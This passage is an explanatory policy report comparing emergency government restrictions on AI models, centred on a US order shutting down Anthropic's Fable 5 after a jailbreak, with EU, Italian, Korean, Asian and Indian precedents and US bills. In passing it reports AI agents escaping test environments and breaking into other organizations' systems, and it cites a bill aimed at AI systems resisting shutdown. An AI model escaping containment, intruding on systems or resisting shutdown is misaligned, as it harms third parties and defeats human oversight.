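Timing was as important as the legal grounds. The government set future start dates for the bans, which gave WeChat's users and TikTok time to get their first injunctions before anyone lost access. If Lutnick had allowed the same 45 days, his order would have taken effect on July 27, almost four weeks after he lifted it. Officials would answer that hackers could exploit a jailbreak within days, while the risk from TikTok's data collection builds up over years. But even a nine-day delay would have given a judge as much time as Nichols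 had for his first ruling.

### Did foreign ownership matter?

Foreign ownership mainly weakened these companies' arguments on the merits. The justices in the 2025 TikTok case held that China's potential control over the company justified singling it out, and stressed that a law against any other speaker would need a separate analysis. They also noted that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who use a foreign product do have them, which helps explain why WeChat's users could win without Tencent joining their suit.

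Anthropic would have had an advantage here because it is an American company. The government could not have justified the June order by pointing to a foreign owner, so it would have needed evidence that foreign spies were likely to get the models.

Anthropic, a domestic company, had fewer procedural protections than Kaspersky or TikTok. The same Commerce bureau that sent Anthropic an immediately binding letter gave Kaspersky written reasons and a chance to respond before banning it. Anthropic could not have demanded that treatment, because Part 791 applies only to technology linked to foreign adversaries. It also could not have argued, as TikTok successfully did, that officials had ignored alternatives, because ECRA blocks ordinary APA claims. If the administration had restricted the models under IEEPA instead, it would have needed a declared emergency, and Anthropic could have asked a judge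 whether officials had considered anything less than a shutdown.

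## How do other jurisdictions restrict AI systems in a hurry?

The European Union has detailed rules for taking an AI model off the market but is not known to have used them. Most emergency restrictions on chatbots outside the United States have come from privacy and internet regulators. Like Lutnick, these regulators acted without going to court first, but most publicly explained what was wrong.

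### The European Commission's powers over models

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers of general-purpose models such as Claude through its AI Office. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a provider that ignores the request up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the request works much like an order. The White House's request to OpenAI carried no stated penalty.

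The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives model providers the same procedural rights that companies selling ordinary products have under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by what deadline. The company must normally have at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company "as soon as possible" and then review the measure promptly.

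Under the normal rule, a company notified on June 12 would have had until June 26 to answer. Under the exception, it could have lost its product the same day, as Anthropic did, though it would have received the exact grounds. Article 18 does not define "as soon as possible" in days. The authority also reviews its own decision.

The European Commission added a faster power in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie (first-look) finding that the provider has broken the Act. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

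Danger alone is not enough for an interim measure. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A jailbreak like the one Amazon found might suggest that a provider had failed to do so, but a narrow bypass of otherwise strong safeguards would be weak evidence of a violation.

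A provider could also argue that the Commission lacked the authority to create this power. The AI Act required the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluating models and imposing fines, but the Act's section on models does not mention interim measures. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, expressly allows them and requires them to have an end date. The AI rules set no end date. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the new rule only describes how to do this quickly.

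A provider gets more time in proceedings that could lead to a fine. It has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft described by Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. It can see every document those findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents, except internal Commission papers, if they promise not to share them with the company. A similar arrangement could have let Anthropic's outside experts examine sensitive evidence about the jailbreak. But the Commission opens its file only after sending preliminary findings, so a provider facing an interim measure might have to respond without seeing the file.

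### Chatbots and national authorities

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems built on them, such as chatbots. National authorities supervise most systems. Under *Article 79*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, an authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority provisionally bans the system. Article 80 sets out a related procedure for systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk.

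Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban. If one does, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, as Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* (2024) sets out. The Commission has six months from the date the authority reported the ban, or 60 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If the Commission rejects the ban, the country must withdraw it, and if the Commission upholds it, every member state must restrict the system. This gives the company a review by a body other than the authority that imposed the ban, but a software product could be obsolete after six months.

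The EU's general product rules also limit what national authorities can do. Authorities must withdraw or recall a seriously dangerous product only if no other effective means would remove the risk (EUR-Lex, 2024). They must assess the danger using a risk assessment that considers how likely the harm is. Lutnick had no comparable duty to consider a milder measure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the AI Office the only enforcer of the AI Act for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude's own app. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and the courts. The AI Office's new role began on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

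For these systems, the AI Office has the same power as national authorities to order a withdrawal or recall, and Article 18 applies to it too. It must tell the authority in each affected country before restricting a system there. It must also publish any decision that finds a company has broken the Act or makes a company's promises binding. It can reopen a case settled by such promises if the facts change materially, the company breaks them, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information the company gave. Lutnick reserved a similar power in his June 30 letter to Anthropic, but he did not publish the letter.

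The 2026 amendments left Articles 79 to 81, 93 and 94 unchanged. They postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so national authorities have fewer violations to act on for now.

### Can an EU court stop a restriction?

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, under a less strict test than the American ultra vires test. The judges can annul a decision if the Commission misread the law, gave inadequate reasons or failed to hear the company, though they usually defer on complex technical assessments. Under the treaty text on EUR-Lex, the company has two months to sue. A company challenging a national authority's order goes to that country's courts instead.

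Customers would have more difficulty, because anyone other than the addressee of a Commission decision must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since 1963, EU judges have interpreted "individually" to mean that the decision affects the person because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Legion, as one of many customers who lost Fable 5, would probably fail that test.

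Suing over an EU restriction does not suspend it, but the court may suspend it if the circumstances require, under Article 278 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016). In a case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the EU General Court (2024) explained that it grants suspensions only exceptionally because it presumes that EU decisions are lawful. The applicant must show a plausible legal case and an urgent need for protection. ByteDance wanted to suspend a decision that subjected it to stricter competition rules. Chambers reported that the court refused on February 9, 2024, about 12 weeks after ByteDance sued, because the company had not proved urgency.

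An AI developer that had lost its main product could more easily show urgency, and the court's president can grant temporary relief before hearing the Commission. But EU judges, like American ones, rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. A firm as large as Anthropic might be shut out of the market for months before winning its case.

### What the Commission has done so far

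The European Commission has so far used its powers to request information. It could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, so it could not enforce them against Fable 5 in June. It sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

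The European Commission had more questions after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reported that the Commission believed it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had affected Europe. She admitted that her officials had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A regulator that learns of an incident so late will struggle to use an emergency power in time.

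Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information so far. The new interim power is therefore untested, and nobody knows how quickly the Commission would hear a company after using it.

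### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT more than three years before the Commission could enforce these rules. On March 30, 2023, its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. He used an urgency procedure that let him sign alone, subject to approval by the authority's board. In the published order, he said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it, and did not check users' ages. He also mentioned a recent data leak.

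OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. It could block them by location without affecting users elsewhere, whereas Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality. OpenAI met the Garante by video on April 5, six days after the order. About a week later, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. By April 30, OpenAI had to explain its use of data, change the legal basis it claimed for training, and let people object or ask it to correct or erase false information about them. It also had to ask Italian users to confirm their age when the service returned, and had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check.

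ChatGPT came back on April 28, 29 days after the order. The ban lasted longer than the one on Fable 5, but for the last two weeks OpenAI knew what it had to do and had a date to plan for. The public could also check whether the Garante's demands related to its original complaint.

The case for acting without a hearing was weaker, because OpenAI had already fixed the leak and most of the other practices had been going on for months. The Garante's best answer was that the alleged violations continued every day and affected children. No court reviewed that argument, because OpenAI negotiated and apparently did not appeal the order, although Italian law allowed an appeal.

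In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for privacy violations, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. A Rome court suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI could get a judge to examine the penalty, but only long after the emergency had ended.

Italy would find it harder to repeat the 2023 order today. OpenAI has since put an Irish company in charge of its European service, so Ireland's privacy authority takes the lead on complaints about the service. Under EU privacy law, another country's authority can still impose an urgent measure within its own territory, but for no more than three months. The AI Act does not take this power away.

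### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante called the answer wholly unsatisfactory and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The Garante has not announced lifting the order, and DeepSeek apparently never appealed. Conditions worked with ChatGPT because OpenAI wanted to return, but they give a regulator little influence over a company that denies being subject to its authority.

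South Korea handled the same app more gently. Its Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. It stopped new downloads on February 15 at the commission's recommendation. Existing users could keep using the app, and anyone could still use the website.

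On April 24 the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent, and in some cases had sent what users typed to an affiliate of ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped sending the typed text to the affiliate and agreed to corrections. Downloads resumed on April 28, 72 days after they had stopped.

The Korean measure was an informal request, like the White House's request to OpenAI, so DeepSeek would have had difficulty appealing the suspension. But the commission announced the request within two days and later published its findings. The suspension also did not apply to existing users. Restricting only new users suits a privacy problem that grows as more people sign up, but it would do little about a jailbreak, because an attacker may already have an account.

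### Grok in Southeast Asia

In early January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making sexual images of real people, including children. Three governments blocked it within about a week:

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Reason given for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 | The social network X, which offers Grok, described new safeguards in writing |
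| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | X confirmed that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | About January 16 | January 21 | The developer promised to fix the image tools |

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on January 3 and January 8. The companies replied to both, but the regulator objected that the replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. It said the block would last until it had verified that the companies had effective safeguards in place. The companies thus had eight days' warning and two chances to answer, even though the harm was already happening. Indonesia's communications ministry restored Grok conditionally and warned that it could block the service again.

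In each country, the officials who imposed the block also lifted it. X and xAI apparently did not appeal. Users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a person appear to be in another country. Help Net Security notes that the European Commission responded to the same images by opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. The Commission left Grok online.

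### India's 48-hour rule

India has a fixed deadline for reviewing an emergency block. Section 69A of its Information Technology Act lets the central government block online information for reasons such as national security and public order. Under rules from 2009, officials normally give the publisher or the company hosting the material at least 48 hours to respond. In an emergency, the top official at the technology ministry can order an immediate block without a hearing, but must record the reasons in writing. The block must go within 48 hours to a committee with members from the law, home affairs and information ministries and the government's cybersecurity agency. The committee makes a recommendation, but the same official makes the final decision and must revoke the block if he or she does not approve it.

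If Commerce had followed this rule, a committee would have had the case by June 14. But the 48-hour deadline is only for sending the case to the committee, and the rule doesn't clearly guarantee the company a hearing within that time. Every committee member works for the government. A more senior committee, also inside the government, reviews blocking orders every two months.

The deadline achieved little in the best-known use of India's emergency rule. On June 29, 2020, after a deadly clash with Chinese soldiers on the border, the government blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It then sent the companies long lists of questions about their data and ownership. The interim ban lasted about seven months before the government made it permanent in January 2021.

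Secrecy makes the orders hard to challenge. The rules require officials to keep blocking requests and actions confidential, and the government often refuses to release its orders. India's Supreme Court upheld the system in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) partly because the rules require written reasons, which a person could use to challenge a block in court. The creator of a satirical website about dowries had to sue to see the order against his site. In 2022, more than three years after the site was blocked, a Delhi court told the government to give him a copy and a hearing.

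India does not appear to have used the emergency rule against a major AI chatbot.

### How the June order compares

| Measure | Published reasons | Company's first chance to respond | Who lifts it | Access to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim measure against a model | Exact grounds to the provider; no clear duty to publish them | "As soon as possible" if urgent | Commission | General Court, for ordinary legal errors |
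| Italy, ChatGPT | Yes | A meeting six days after the order | Garante, on published conditions | Italian courts |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Yes | Before downloads stopped | DeepSeek, after the commission's findings | Doubtful, because DeepSeek agreed |
| Malaysia, Grok | Yes | Eight days before the block | Regulator, after checking safeguards | Malaysian courts |
| India, emergency rule | Often none | No fixed time; committee gets the case within 48 hours | Technology ministry | High courts, sometimes without a copy of the order |
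| US, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Calls that afternoon | Commerce Secretary | Only on narrow grounds |

The June order fares worst on published reasons and access to a court. Anthropic did better on speed, since officials spoke to it before the written order arrived and let its product return sooner than Italy or South Korea did in their cases. However, privacy and image-abuse cases are easier to explain in public, because describing missing age checks doesn't help anyone attack a computer. That difference justifies withholding the details of a jailbreak, but not the legal basis for the order or the conditions for lifting it.

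### What could users abroad do?

Foreign governments treated the June shutdown as a problem of dependence on American models. At a G7 lunch that month with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said doing so would hurt both the American companies and the economies that build on their models, according to National Law Review.

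Customers can protect themselves by running a model whose weights they have downloaded. But according to the same article, the leading downloadable models are Chinese, and using them can create legal risks for businesses subject to US export controls. By its estimate, the United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, which leaves few countries able to build a substitute quickly.

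A user abroad had weak legal options. American courts generally give foreigners due process rights only if they have property or a presence in the United States, so a French hospital that lost access to Fable 5 probably could not have demanded a hearing. It might still have argued, as the Chinese textile company Changji did, that the order exceeded the export control statute, although Commerce had listed Changji by name. The hospital could have shown more easily than an American customer that Lutnick's order caused its loss, because the order covered the hospital directly.

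Perhaps the hospital could also have appealed to the head of BIS, since the appeal rule does not mention nationality. But it would have faced the same slow procedure as Anthropic and had less information.

Courts at home would have offered little more, because they generally cannot hear a case against a foreign government over an act like an export order. The EU's "blocking statute" lets European companies recover losses caused by certain American sanctions laws, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover ECRA. A subscriber could have asked Anthropic for a refund, but not for the model itself, because Anthropic could not lawfully supply it.

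No foreign user is known to have sued over the June order.

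## What would a better procedure look like?

Most critics of the June order accept that the government needs the power to withdraw a dangerous AI model. They want Congress to say when officials may use that power and what they owe the developer afterwards.

### Who has proposed what

Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wrote that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also accepts a power to block unsafe models, but objects to using it after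 customers have come to rely on one.

*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, offers the most detailed plan from outside Congress. It recommends three reforms. First, Commerce would publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model, and Congress would then enact them. Second, CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, would review models, and BIS could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. Third, before suspending public access, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

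Parts of this plan would work badly in an emergency. Requiring ongoing harm would stop officials from acting before anyone is hurt, and the Fable 5 bypass was found by Amazon researchers, not attackers. Relying on CAISI is also risky. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, said CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the Fable dispute, according to thezvi. The Atlantic Council itself warns that CAISI is underfunded and that companies may stop sharing information with it if what they share can trigger enforcement.

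Ball would regulate developers more than individual models. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model approved. Under Ball's plan, as thezvi summarizes it, private auditors would check companies' safety practices under government supervision, starting from the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Political institutions would decide how much safety is enough, and technical bodies would work out how to measure it. The plan might make emergencies rarer, but it doesn't settle what officials owe a developer when one happens.

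Vagle wants any licensing system for model weights to include speech protections. These would matter most before a release, when the government can still stop people from downloading the weights. Protections like those for films would require the government to justify a ban in court quickly.

### Two bills in Congress

House members introduced two bills on July 23, 2026 that would grant emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would give them to the Commerce Secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give them to the Department of Homeland Security. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the first bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) for the second.

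| | Atlantic Council | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Broad, ongoing harm | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as an AI system resisting shutdown |
| Before the order | A notice period set in published criteria | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | Consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director, but no notice to the company |
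| First review | An appeal set in published criteria | Expedited hearing, with the burden of proof on Commerce | Petition within 48 hours and an answer within 5 days; silence means no |
| Court | Not specified | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| Expiry | 30 days | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |

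The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June by requiring Commerce to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and to lift it once Anthropic met those conditions or the risk passed. But a provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, almost four weeks longer than the actual order did.

Whether the June facts would have met the bill's trigger is less clear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that the help was publicly available because eight other models gave it. But a separate exclusion covers only information that people can find in a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model), which suggests that help from rival models might not count as publicly available.

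The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick gave a different reason for restricting the models, that foreign military intelligence might get them. Commerce could argue that it may still use export controls to prevent that, so Congress would probably have to amend ECRA as well.

The AI Kill Switch Act targets a different danger, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It excludes events during structured testing, which probably rules out the Amazon finding. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the act would even cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that incident began inside an OpenAI test.

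Neither bill had become law by late November. Lieu wants his passed before this Congress ends on January 3, but it was still in committee on November 26. Trahan had proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws but had not published new text. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte said in November that House Republicans hoped an AI bill from the summer would pass before January 3, but it is unclear whether that bill includes the emergency power.

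Any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again in the new Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a bill limiting the President's officials would need his signature or many Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

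### The case for speed and secrecy

Some supporters of licensing want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of ordinary administrative procedure, because models improve faster than agencies can write rules. The White House can review a major rule for up to 90 days before an agency proposes it and for up to another 90 before the agency issues it, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. These steps alone can take 210 to 240 days, and a safety test written at the start may be obsolete by the end.

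This argument is good for general rules but weaker for orders to a single company. An agency can tell a developer why its product is offline without holding a public comment period. ECRA already exempts Commerce from most of the APA, and Lutnick used that freedom to issue an order without detailed reasons or an end date. Congress cannot waive the Fifth Amendment, so a regulator exempt from the APA would still owe due process.

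Security officials can also argue against more procedure. A hearing takes up the time of the few people who understand the threat. Written reasons may reveal how the government learned of it, or help attackers find the flaw. A mistaken restriction also does less harm than a failure to restrict, since a developer can usually survive two weeks without a product, while an attack on a hospital may kill people. The Atlantic Council quotes a White House official who told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". On that account, more procedure would only have given a reluctant company more time.

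These are strong reasons to let officials act before a hearing and keep technical evidence confidential, but much weaker reasons to deny a hearing once the model is offline, because delay no longer exposes anyone to it.

### The design choices

To restrict a deployed system, officials should have to show that a bypass of the system's safeguards probably gives users a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere. This is more realistic than requiring them to show that an attack is more likely than not, which they can rarely do. For the first few days, reasonable grounds to believe that the bypass gives users such an ability could be enough. Even this lower standard has drawbacks, because it would prevent officials from acting on a hunch that turns out to be right, and a developer may still lose its product for several days over evidence that later proves wrong.

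A better procedure would start with the narrowest measure. Officials could block cybersecurity requests, suspend suspicious accounts or limit bulk use before they shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for action "proportionate" to the incident and lists slowing a system or moving users to an earlier version among the measures regulators should consider. But a partial block may depend on the same kind of filter that has just failed, so officials should be able to order a full shutdown at once if they explain why a narrower measure would not work. Developers would have to build the means to sort users and requests in advance, which costs money and may require collecting more personal data.

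If officials gave the developer a one-page written explanation within a day, the developer could answer the actual concern. The explanation would take officials a few hours to write and might leak, though they could put sensitive details in a confidential attachment. A formal finding that its product is dangerous could also be costly for a company like Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because investors and people suing the company might use it.

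A hearing within five days would be about as fast as the emergency procedures for pesticides and pilots. Officials would have to prepare a case while still investigating, and might lose because their tests were unfinished. The developer should be able to ask for more time if it isn't ready either, but its product would stay offline while it prepared.

**An independent reviewer with cleared counsel.** A federal judge would be a safer reviewer than a new AI commission because the President can't fire judges. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court let the President remove the heads of most regulatory agencies at will, so a commission would be less independent than it looked, as a commentator quoted by thezvi points out. Lawyers with security clearances could see the classified evidence on the developer's behalf. But each additional person who sees it makes a leak more likely, and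 judges may misunderstand technical evidence. The developer would also have to trust a lawyer who couldn't discuss the evidence with its engineers, so it would need a cleared technical expert too.

A better procedure could include a **sunset**, a date when the order expires unless officials renew it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have ended it early, but the shortest limit proposed so far, the Atlantic Council's 30 days, would not have. A short limit can let an order lapse while officials are still testing a fix, and attackers may wait for that. Repeated renewals can also hurt the developer, because customers can't plan around a restriction that might end every two weeks.

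**The burden of proof on renewal.** To renew an order, the Atlantic Council would require new evidence, while the FRONTIER Act would require a fresh finding. The bill's approach is better, because an unfixed flaw can be just as dangerous when the order comes up for renewal, even if no one has learned anything new. The government should have to prove that the danger continues, and the developer should have to show that its fix works. Under this rule, officials would sometimes have to lift an order while they still had doubts, and the developer would have to hand over test results that might reveal other weaknesses.

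**Publication.** Officials should publish the legal basis for the order, its scope and the conditions for lifting it. Attackers would learn from even this much that a weakness may exist, but users notice a shutdown anyway. The Atlantic Council would let the government keep some technical details of its tests classified. Publication would embarrass the developer, but other companies would learn what to avoid.

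**Protection for customers.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to tell users about an order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. Congress could also let customers submit written objections or apply for exemptions. That would have suited Legion and the hospitals and utilities that defend their own networks. But each exemption would give attackers another account to steal. Developers would also have to keep the service running for a few exempted customers, who might ask the judge for something that undermined the developers' own negotiations.

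These protections would also require staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving a new Commerce office many duties, including advising on emergency orders, while doing little to establish it.

### Running June 12 through an illustrative clock

Suppose Congress had set the following clock. It is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed these exact terms:

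- the order can take effect immediately, but written reasons must follow within 24 hours;
- a federal judge holds a hearing within five days and rules within two more;
- the order expires after 14 days unless the government proves to the judge that the danger continues.

In the first version, government testers had used the Amazon technique on harder tasks and obtained working attacks that other public models could not produce, and a hostile group was looking for the technique. In the second, Anthropic was right that the technique did nothing other public models couldn't do.

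| Date | Step | If the threat was real | If it was not | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Order takes effect | Everyone loses both models | The same | Everyone lost both models |
| June 13 | Written reasons due | Anthropic learns what testers achieved | Anthropic learns that the case rests on the Amazon report | No specific reasons in writing |
| June 17 | Hearing | Officials show the judge the attacks in private | Anthropic shows that other models match the results | Talks with Commerce |
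| June 19 | Ruling | Fable 5 stays offline; Mythos 5 may return for vetted partners | The judge ends the order | Talks with Commerce |
| June 26 | Expiry | Government renews the order if the fix is unproven | Order already over | Mythos 5 returned for approved organizations |
| June 30 | | Government lifts the order if the fix holds | Order already over | Lutnick lifted the order |

If the threat was real, the time limit would have done little harm to security, because Fable 5 would have stayed offline during the review. The main drawbacks would have been the risk of a leak and the time officials spent in court. Ordinary users would have waited just as long, or longer if Anthropic's new filter stopped the Amazon technique but not the variations that testers had found. The procedure would mostly have helped people who were not part of the problem, because officials would have had to justify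 keeping Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the model those engineers were trying to fix, and would have needed separate evidence against Mythos 5.

If the threat was not real, Fable 5 could have returned on about June 20. The public would have gone without it for about eight days instead of 19, and Legion would have had no reason to sue on June 23. But this assumes that Anthropic would have had its comparison with other models ready by June 17, and that the judge would not have deferred to officials who warned that the next jailbreak might be worse. If the judge had deferred, the order would still have expired on June 26 unless the government could prove that danger.

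In both versions, everyone, including Americans, would still have lost access to the models on the first evening. The clock also would not have covered an informal request like the 1 p.m. phone call.

Anthropic might also have waived its right to a hearing. A developer that expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model may prefer a quick private deal, as Anthropic apparently did. Congress could not easily prevent such deals, but it could require officials to publish their reasons for a restriction and let customers object even when the developer does not.
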